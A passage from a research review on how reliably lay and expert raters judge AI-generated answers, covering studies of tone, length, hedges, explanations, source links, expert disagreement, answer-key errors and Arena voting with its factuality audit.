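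Asking raters to judge facts separately doesn't fully solve this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some raters an answer that the model had written to a different request. A recipe for sloe gin is just as accurate under an unrelated question, and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They rightly marked these answers down for relevance and did not mark them down for repetition or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, which suggests that a poor general impression affects how raters judge facts. The influence can also run the other way, as people who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

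### Length, and the model's own confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to state the probability that an AI answer was correct. Unlike yes-or-no verdicts on errors, these probabilities show how sure a rater is, so the researchers could measure calibration and discrimination directly. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers, each with an explanation.

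The study compared these judgements with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it picked. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The AUC for their confidence in the answers was 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o, so they were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one only about six times in ten. The AUC for the models' own confidence was 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it did not reach readers.

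People were also badly calibrated in the GPT-3.5 experiments, where their stated confidence differed from the share of correct answers by about 29 percentage points on average. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so someone who expected it to perform as well as usual would look overconfident. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because AUC doesn't change when confidence in every answer rises or falls by the same amount.

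Participants who thought they knew a topic did not do significantly better. Those who expected to get more than half of similar questions right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others. When people answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the AI's answer, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Raters' own sense of whether they are qualified seems to be a poor basis for choosing them.

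In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People's confidence in the answers rose with each step up in stated certainty or length. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

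Length is hard to vary alone, since a longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words. But if those reasons had helped readers judge the answer, the AUC should have risen. The changes in tone sometimes changed the content too, because GPT-3.5 invented doubts when told to sound unsure. For example, in a physics question about two carts that stick together after a collision, the unsure version of a correct answer suggested that the carts might still move in different directions.

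In this experiment, the stated certainty had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if it matched the model's own confidence, p:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

The researchers reused existing data rather than running a new trial, keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to fit this rule. In these data, both calibration and discrimination were clearly better than with ordinary explanations, though still worse than the model's own. The formula for cue validity predicts this improvement, because the rule makes "I am sure" more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. This matters less for rating, which is mostly a matter of spotting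 doubtful answers.

### Hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied how hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", affect whether people rely on an AI's answers. The researchers told 25 people that an AI called Marvin was answering questions about obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the start of each reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain and only about 10% of the time when it sounded unsure. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on the certain ones.

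The setting is artificial, because participants had only the wording to go on. The result for plain statements still matters for rating, since most AI answers are plain statements, and these can get the benefit of a confident tone without claiming certainty. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions in 2023 without asking about certainty, only about 5% of the answers said anything about it.

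Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, with the complete answer on screen and feedback after every choice. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. In the first group, Marvin sounded sure only when it was right, and people made the best choice 97% of the time. In the second, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was well calibrated after that. People made the best choice in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones, so they never fully recovered. The third group saw five hesitant but correct answers instead, and went from 66% to 98%. The researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so these figures probably overstate somewhat how well people choose.

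Feedback made this learning possible, as it did in the weight-guessing experiment. Raters who get no feedback are more like the first group, who trusted anything that did not sound doubtful.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 workers on Mechanical Turk eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Two of the three groups saw hedges on half the answers, chosen at random. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

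| Group | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Over all eight questions combined, first-person hedges raised accuracy significantly, from 63.9% to 72.8%, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. The split in the table comes from an exploratory analysis and is less certain.

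Random hedges probably helped because they made people check answers, even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A hedge can therefore help by showing readers which answers are doubtful or by prompting them to look something up. The trivia and multiple-choice experiments mainly tested the first effect, which is the only one that can help a rater who has no time to check.

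The AI's answers also discouraged people from checking. People searched the internet on about 93% of questions without AI, but on 19% when they saw unhedged AI answers. People who saw a wrong AI answer did much worse than people who saw no answer, even when the wrong answer included first-person hedges. The drop in searching may help explain why telling crowdworkers to check facts online has so little effect, because the text in front of them already looks like the result of a search.

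However, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the cautious answers got the lowest quality scores. Zhou and colleagues found a similar but small bias against uncertainty in four public preference datasets, including WebGPT's comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.5% of chosen texts and 5.0% of rejected ones. They found no matching preference for expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

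A reward model trained on this data had a stronger bias. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.0, certain ones 0.8 and uncertain ones −1.9. The test used only fragments, such as "I think it's" in reply to a question about a capital. These are unlike normal training answers, so the size of the penalty may differ for full answers. If the model also scores full answers lower when they express uncertainty, training on such ratings would discourage the wording that helps people find wrong answers.

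### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help a rater spot a wrong answer, because the argument for it may be bad. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 US adults. Each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation written by ChatGPT and with or without three links to sources.

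| Shown with the answer | Agreement with correct answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. Adding explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answer. Without links, the average ratings were nearly identical, at 5.52 out of 7 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

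Links worked better, raising agreement with correct answers and lowering it with wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. They also raised confidence in both kinds of answer, so some participants probably took the mere presence of links as a good sign. The links were real and relevant, so the benefit may not extend to references that only look convincing. In large sets of public votes, people also prefer answers with citations.

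Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can spot a contradiction without outside knowledge, much as they can check Goldman's exoteric claims. But there were only three such explanations, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

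A more recent experiment varied how persuasively the AI's explanations were written. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each choice, participants learned whether they had been right.

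People's accuracy was much the same in all four conditions (p = 0.44), and so was the match between their confidence and their accuracy. The researchers had expected more persuasive text to make people follow the AI more and perform worse. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. Extremely persuasive text did not increase this further, and reliance seemed to fall, perhaps because readers found the text overdone.

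The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but an exploratory analysis suggests that they increased reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. This may explain why accuracy didn't improve. If reliance had risen equally for both, accuracy should have risen slightly, because the AI was right 70% of the time. For a rater, relying more on wrong answers means a higher false positive rate. However, the tasks were quite different from judging technical text, because participants could see the same facts about each person as the AI, and most people have some idea of what makes a student fail.

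Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report similar null results, but their judges were two AI models. The models assessed forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a written explanation, and made 2,730 judgements over five tasks. Explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on any task. In one task, the researchers corrupted the input data to make the forecasts unreliable. The judges recognised this in 30% of cases without an explanation and in only 15% with one, apparently because the text made a bad forecast sound sensible. Lukassen and colleagues say that the study isn't direct evidence about people. It is more relevant to schemes that replace human raters with AI.

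### The cues compared

The most consistent finding in these experiments is that assertive wording, greater length and explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers. None of these has reliably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The cues that did help either carried information about whether an answer was correct or got people to check it.

Two features of the experiments limit how far they apply to current rating work. In most of them, between a quarter and a half of the AI's answers were wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so raters now have to find rarer and probably subtler errors, which none of these experiments tested. Participants also had little experience with the system they were judging. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that regular users might learn where an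 AI fails, or might come to trust it for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

| Cue | Effect on belief | Effect on discrimination | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | Raters report fewer factual errors | Worse: raters ranked assertive and cautious answers in the wrong order | Moderate. Many ratings, but few gold labels, and content changed with tone (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Complex language | No clear effect on perceived errors; goes with higher quality scores | No clear effect | Weak. One study, on everyday tasks (Hosking and colleagues) |
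| Longer explanation | More confidence | None found | Fairly strong. Same result across three models' answers combined (Steyvers and colleagues) |
| Any explanation, compared with none | More agreement with right and wrong answers | Little or no gain | Fairly strong. Two experiments with over 300 people each (Kim and colleagues, 2025; Marusich and colleagues) |
| Persuasive explanation, compared with neutral | No clear increase | No clear change | Moderate. One large experiment, on non-technical predictions (Marusich and colleagues) |
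| Hedges placed at random | Less agreement and less confidence in the AI | Better when people can look things up | Moderate. Overall gain significant for first-person hedges only (Kim and colleagues, 2024) |
| Hedges matched to likely correctness | Less confidence in doubtful answers | Better | Moderate. One result from filtered data, another from small groups with feedback (Steyvers and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues) |
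| Links to sources | More confidence; more agreement with right answers, less with wrong ones | Better | Moderate. One experiment, with real and relevant links (Kim and colleagues, 2025) |
| Contradictions in an explanation | Less agreement with wrong answers | Probably better | Weak. Three answers, with contradictions that arose by chance (Kim and colleagues, 2025) |

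## Non-expert ratings checked against experts and answer keys

The style experiments show which features sway raters, but researchers added those features deliberately. Other studies use more ordinary answers and compare non-experts' ratings with more reliable judgments from specialists or an answer key. Most of these studies tested models from 2022 to 2024, so the model error rates they report are out of date, but their findings about raters are probably less so.

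### Medical and programming answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged whether the information in each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high-accuracy if no physician said "no" and at most two said "maybe", and as low-accuracy if most said "maybe" or "no".

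The researchers then showed 96 people from Prolific ten answers each, without naming the source. The answers came from a pool of 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 by HealthTap's doctors.

| Participants' judgement | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
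| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

None of the differences between the two kinds of AI answer was statistically significant. Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers, but this overstates their false positive rate because accepting some of those answers was not clearly wrong. An answer with three "maybes" and one "yes" counted as low-accuracy, and "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation.

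Participants were also poor at telling the two kinds of AI answer apart. Their yes-or-no verdicts on validity imply an AUC of about 0.54, lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found for ordinary explanations. However, the differences were all in the right direction, and with only 30 answers of each kind, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to distinguish them. Participants also had few cues, because the two kinds of answer were similar in length, sentiment and readability.

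The doctors' answers got the lowest scores in every row. Participants said they understood them less well than the AI's, and some contained typing errors and broken sentences. But when other physicians rated both sets of answers without knowing which were which, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. Lay readers may have marked the doctors' answers down for being hard to follow, much as Oppenheimer's students marked down writing with needlessly long words.

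Programmers can check answers more easily than patients can, because they can often run the code. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from a programming forum and found incorrect information in 52% of them. When 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, they overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, citing its thoroughness and well-written language. With only 12 participants, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that some relevant skill helps raters spot errors but isn't enough to make them reliable.

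### The reasons raters give

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired one to three experts in each of seven fields, including biology, law and history. Every expert had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. For each question, taken from Reddit, the experts chose the better of two answers and wrote a paragraph to justify the choice. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and produced 260 judgements. Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these justifications with 50 from the crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT.

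The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 justifications, and the crowdworkers in 20. Experts gave completeness as their deciding reason 12 times, and crowdworkers six times. Both groups' most common deciding reason was ease of understanding. Crowdworkers were far more likely than experts to decide on conciseness or specific detail, which anyone can see without knowing the subject.

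One question was whether the body absorbs all blood clots. An expert faulted an answer for wrongly claiming that blood thinners can break down clots. A reader without medical training would probably see this claim as useful extra information.

The gap between 36 and 20 is hard to interpret because the two groups judged different questions and answers from different models. WebGPT's crowdworkers could skip the explanation, and those who wrote one wrote about a third as much as the experts, which left less room to mention accuracy. Nakano and colleagues had also told the crowdworkers to judge whether a source supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. The counts cover only what raters mentioned, so they don't measure whether raters, including the experts, judged accuracy correctly.

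The crowdworkers' preference for concise answers also seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people are more confident in answers with longer explanations. The two results may be compatible, because a reader can believe a long answer and still prefer a short one. The crowdworkers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones.

Experts who value completeness can prefer a less cautious answer. A Reddit user answering why men go bald on top of the head first began by saying that the matter seemed unsettled, then gave one theory. GPT-3 gave two causes, hormones and the environment, without this caveat. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered more, but noted that baldness is mostly genetic.

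Part of the same study compares lay and expert judgments of the same answers. In 65 of the 140 pairs, Reddit users had written both answers, and one had received more upvotes. Experts preferred the more upvoted answer 62% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure ranged from 40% in technology to 80% in history, but each field had only five or ten pairs, so these differences are unreliable. Upvotes therefore predicted expert preference only weakly, and Xu and colleagues themselves treat them as a noisy sign of quality.

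### Style without knowledge

An answer key can settle a factual question more firmly than an expert's preference can. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used one to test a popular way of building cheap chatbots by training a small open model on a stronger model's answers. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

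The researchers also ran the models on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge with known answers, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Extra training | Smaller LLaMA (7 billion parameters) | Larger LLaMA (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

General imitation training made the models worse at the test but brought their style close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the first model's answers and 98% of the second's, the same share as for ChatGPT. In one example, the imitation explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in the same format as ChatGPT, with an opening paragraph,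 a list and a summary, but its answer was completely wrong.

A developer who relied only on the crowdworkers' ratings would have concluded that the imitation model had nearly caught up. The ratings were misleading even though Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming questions from the prompts because they thought crowdworkers could not review them reliably.

This evidence is about whole models, though, rather than individual answers. The crowdworkers did not rate the Natural Questions answers, so the study doesn't show how many factual errors they missed, and on some prompts the imitation model may have deserved its rating. Part of the drop in test scores may also come from format. Only exact matches earned credit, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training and tests of this kind. Format is less likely to explain why the imitation models scored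 so far below ChatGPT, which is also conversational.

Machine translation researchers had met the same problem years earlier. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 study in which automatic scores matched experts' judgments of translations better than crowdworkers' judgments did. It also cites evidence that raters who give a single overall score put fluency ahead of factual accuracy.

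### Care and reading skill

Some differences between groups of raters have little to do with subject knowledge. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) used a test to screen candidates for checking summaries of science fiction stories. Candidates judged whether a story supported clauses from its summary. The researchers had falsified half of the clauses, for example by adding a "not" or swapping one character's name for another. Stories in this collection average about 5,200 words, and each contains everything a reader needs to judge the clauses.

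Workers on Mechanical Turk got 62% of the clauses right, where guessing would give 50%. They were all experienced, with the site's "Master's" qualification and approval ratings of 90% or more. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience got 90% right. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.15 for the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.71 for the freelancers.

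The task required no expert knowledge, so the gap must come from care, time and reading skill. The freelancers edited, proofread or taught for a living. They also earned $15 an hour during the screening and were competing for a longer job, which gave them good reason to be careful.

Xu and colleagues' experts spent up to half an hour on a question, while WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes, so some of the experts' attention to accuracy may come from having more time rather than greater knowledge. Isolating the effect of knowledge would require giving experts and laypeople the same answers, instructions, time and pay. Shekar and colleagues came closest by having both groups judge the same answers, but they asked physicians whether all the information was accurate and laypeople whether the response was valid.

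### How far experts agree

If experts contradict one another, a non-expert who disagrees with one of them may not be wrong. Xu and colleagues measured agreement among experts in the four fields where they had more than one. In a larger study of the same kind, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts compare GPT-4's answers to 698 questions with the most popular answers on Reddit. They measured agreement with a statistic similar to kappa, on which 0 also means chance level.

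| Field | Agreement in Xu and colleagues | Agreement in Sachdeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Physics | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | one expert only | 0.20 |
| Economics | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Technology | one expert only | 0.53 |
| Law | one expert only | 0.59 |
| History | 0.65 | 0.52 |

If raters choose each of two answers about equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on 70% of pairs, and 0.65 means they agree on about 83%. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time on InstructGPT's answers. The studies used different questions, but nothing here suggests that experts agree on the better answer much more often than ordinary raters do.

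The physics figure of 0.01 is based on very little data. Sachdeva and colleagues got judgments from more than one expert on only about 15% of the questions, including roughly 14 in physics. Their experts were also fairly junior, aged 22 to 32, with an undergraduate or graduate degree in the field.

These experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. Judging by the errors they marked, its answers were better overall than the Reddit users', so the preference was at least partly deserved. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that fluent and persuasive writing also contributed. If they are right, style can influence even raters with a degree in the subject.

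People can disagree about which answer is better without disagreeing about the facts. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to their weighing qualities such as completeness and clarity differently. They also found that experts agreed more when both answers came from people than when one came from a model, and training pairs usually contain only model answers.

Raters seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. When Krishna and colleagues' freelancers judged real summaries one clause at a time, all three raters gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses in story summaries and 74% of clauses in summaries of biomedical papers. The resulting scores for story summaries typically differed between raters by 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 18.5 points when raters scored each summary as a whole. Different people gave the whole-summary scores, so the change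 in task may not explain all of the improvement.

Separate criteria were not enough in a recent study of mental health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages from people with symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm.

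Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between answers. The correlation was 0.20 for correctness, which they defined as agreement with clinical evidence, and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight criteria. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the correctness figure to only 0.43.

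The psychiatrists disagreed in consistent ways. One criterion was whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 on this, and explained in an interview that a high score required the AI to remind the user that it was not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the answer did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave 163 a 2. Scores differed most on answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and least on answers about ADHD.

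The low reliability figures need some care, because the measure falls when all the answers are of similar quality and there is little real variation to detect. These answers mostly scored around 4, and scores differed from the group's mean by only about half a point on average. The measure also falls when one rater is stricter than another. That matters less for RLHF based on pairwise comparisons, since a psychiatrist who takes half a point off every answer would still choose the same one from each pair. But the psychiatrists would still differ in what they valued, and a reward model trained on their combined choices might reflect a standard that none of them holds.

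For questions like these, a layperson's false positive rate would depend on whose verdict counted as correct. The problem is much smaller for a question such as whether blood thinners dissolve clots, which the experts can settle by looking up the evidence.

### When the better verdict is wrong

Experts can also agree and be wrong, or miss an error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied ten scientists and engineers with between 10 and 45 years of research experience. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, so few people could be better qualified to judge the answers. A system built on Mixtral, a fairly small open model from 2023, answered the questions from the text of the papers. The experts first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again with a checklist of possible errors.

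Without the checklist, all ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper. One found an explanation of diffractive optics that listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle they work on. The explanation sounded technical and coherent, so a non-expert would have had little reason to doubt it.

Only one of the ten noticed invented citation details, such as false author names, dates or page numbers, and only because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. These counts aren't detection rates, because each scientist saw different answers and nobody counted all the false citations in them. Still, checking a page number takes no scientific knowledge. The scientists' expertise drew their attention to the science,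 and most of them overlooked errors that a careful layperson with the paper in hand could have found.

Knowing the source of an answer can also affect experts' ratings. Shekar and colleagues had three of their physicians grade the AI's answers and the HealthTap doctors' answers while knowing who wrote each one. These physicians rated the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy and completeness, while the six physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The two groups contained different people, but general strictness can't easily explain the result, because a strict physician would have marked down both kinds of answer.

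This weakens the study's main comparison, because the physicians who labeled answers "high-accuracy" or "low-accuracy" knew they were grading AI. If knowing this led them to mark down some sound answers, laypeople who accepted those answers were right, and the study underestimated the gap between the two kinds of answer.

Answer keys have a similar weakness on very hard questions, because the person who works out the answers may make mistakes. These mistakes matter more as models improve. The figures below assume a set of 1,000 questions, an answer key that is wrong on 4% of them, and a model whose wrong answers never match the key's errors.

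| Share of answers that are really correct | Correct answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked wrong | Share of "wrong" answers that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 400 | 6% |
| 90% | 36 | 100 | 26% |
| 98% | 39 | 20 | 66% |

The key's errors hardly matter for the weakest model, but of the 59 answers marked wrong for the strongest model, 39 are correct. A rater who judged all of the strongest model's answers perfectly would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of 66%.

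## Votes from public comparison sites

Expert reviews and answer keys are slow and expensive to produce, so they cover few of the questions that people ask. Public comparison sites collect millions of votes on questions their users wrote, but they usually have no record of which answers were correct.

### How the sites collect votes

The best-known site is Arena, which was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Arena reports more than 10 million users a month and over 82 million votes in total. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the user votes for the answer that "best fits your needs". Users can also declare a tie or call both answers bad. They see the models' names only after voting.

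Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model a rating. Reward models use the same formula to link scores to choices. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking. Developers can also test unreleased models anonymously and receive the conversations, so votes can influence how models develop as well as how they rank. Compar:IA, a French government site described in *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), works in much the same way.

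Voters on these sites judge answers to their own questions, unlike paid raters, who usually get their questions from a developer. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, sorted about 124,000 English requests to Arena by purpose and found that 38% sought information, twice the share for writing, the next largest category. After the vote, Arena shows which models wrote the answers but not which answer was right, so voting doesn't teach people which cues they can trust.

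Other users are only testing the models. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?*. About 30% of the requests were about programming or AI, and 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular test of chatbots. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of these greetings, even though the replies often barely differed, so some votes are probably close to random.

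### Votes on mathematics problems

Mathematics is one of the few subjects in which votes can be compared with correct answers. Jung and colleagues found 2,773 requests with a definite mathematical answer and had two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark both replies to each. They kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these pairs (about 490), only one reply was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong reply.

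This is better than the AUC of about 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues found when people judged AI answers one at a time. Seeing two answers side by side may help, because if they disagree, the voter can infer that at least one is wrong. Some voters probably already knew the solution. Jung and colleagues also excluded pairs on which the AI markers disagreed, which may have removed many of the hardest problems. Voters' mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or calculations that needed precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

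In 67% of the pairs, both replies were right, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those pairs. Correctness can't explain those votes, and neither can any single style, since 50% of the winning replies were notably concise and 48% elaborated beyond the minimum. As models improve, more pairs will contain two correct answers, so votes on such problems will reflect accuracy less and other qualities more.

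### How much voters penalise inaccuracy

Fradkin and colleagues used 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much inaccuracy lowers an answer's chance of winning, across all kinds of request. An AI model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers gave each answer a value that depended on its accuracy, length, formatting and tone, and on the model that wrote it. The difference between two answers' values determines how likely each is to win, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

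An answer that scores 7 loses 0.29 points of value compared with a perfect 10, and one that scores 3 loses 1.3 points. The table shows how this affects an average user's choice between two otherwise identical answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Votes for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 | Accuracy 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy 7 | Accuracy 3 | 73% |
| Longer by one standard deviation (roughly three times as long) | Shorter | 60% |

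Accuracy mattered more than any other feature in the study, but most of its effect came from the low end of the scale. Voters almost never chose an answer that scored 0, but a score of 7, which allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, hurt an answer's chances less than being much shorter than its rival. One answer that scored 5 gave the right dates for China's college entrance exam in 2023 and 2024, then wrongly said that the exam usually falls on the last weekend of June. Under the formula, a perfect answer would beat one with that score only 62% of the time.

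The penalty also varied between people and requests. The researchers estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, but this figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well with 10% of users mildly preferring inaccurate answers. The penalty was smaller for requests where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted.

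The accuracy scores are uncertain. When a second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted answers into low, middle and high accuracy, it agreed with the first judge on 81% of them overall, but on only 46% of those the first judge had put in the middle. For creative requests with nothing to check, the scores measured consistency and how well the answer followed instructions instead of factual accuracy. Random mistakes in the scores would make the estimated penalty too small, as in Hosking and colleagues' regression.

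A small penalty for minor errors could mean that voters don't notice them or don't mind them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, more than asked for any other value. Missed errors are therefore the more likely explanation, although the survey participants weren't Arena voters. Participants also meant different things by truthfulness, including claims with sources, expert opinion and unpopular views. A vote doesn't record which of these a person had in mind, or whether truth affected the choice.

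### Arena's factuality audit

In July 2026 Arena began checking facts directly and offering an optional ranking that combines the results with votes. It takes a random sample of comparisons, extracts the claims from each answer, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable online. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities to fit a set of claims it had already verified.

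The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win:

A's share of the win = sigmoid((A's average − B's average) / τ)

Arena sets τ so that these results vary about as much as people's votes do. Suppose A makes five claims with an average probability of 96%, B makes ten with an average of 86%, and τ is 0.1. The gap of 0.10 divided by τ is 1, so A gets sigmoid(1), or 73% of the win. On average, B would contain more true claims than A (8.6 against 4.8), but also more false ones (1.4 against 0.2).

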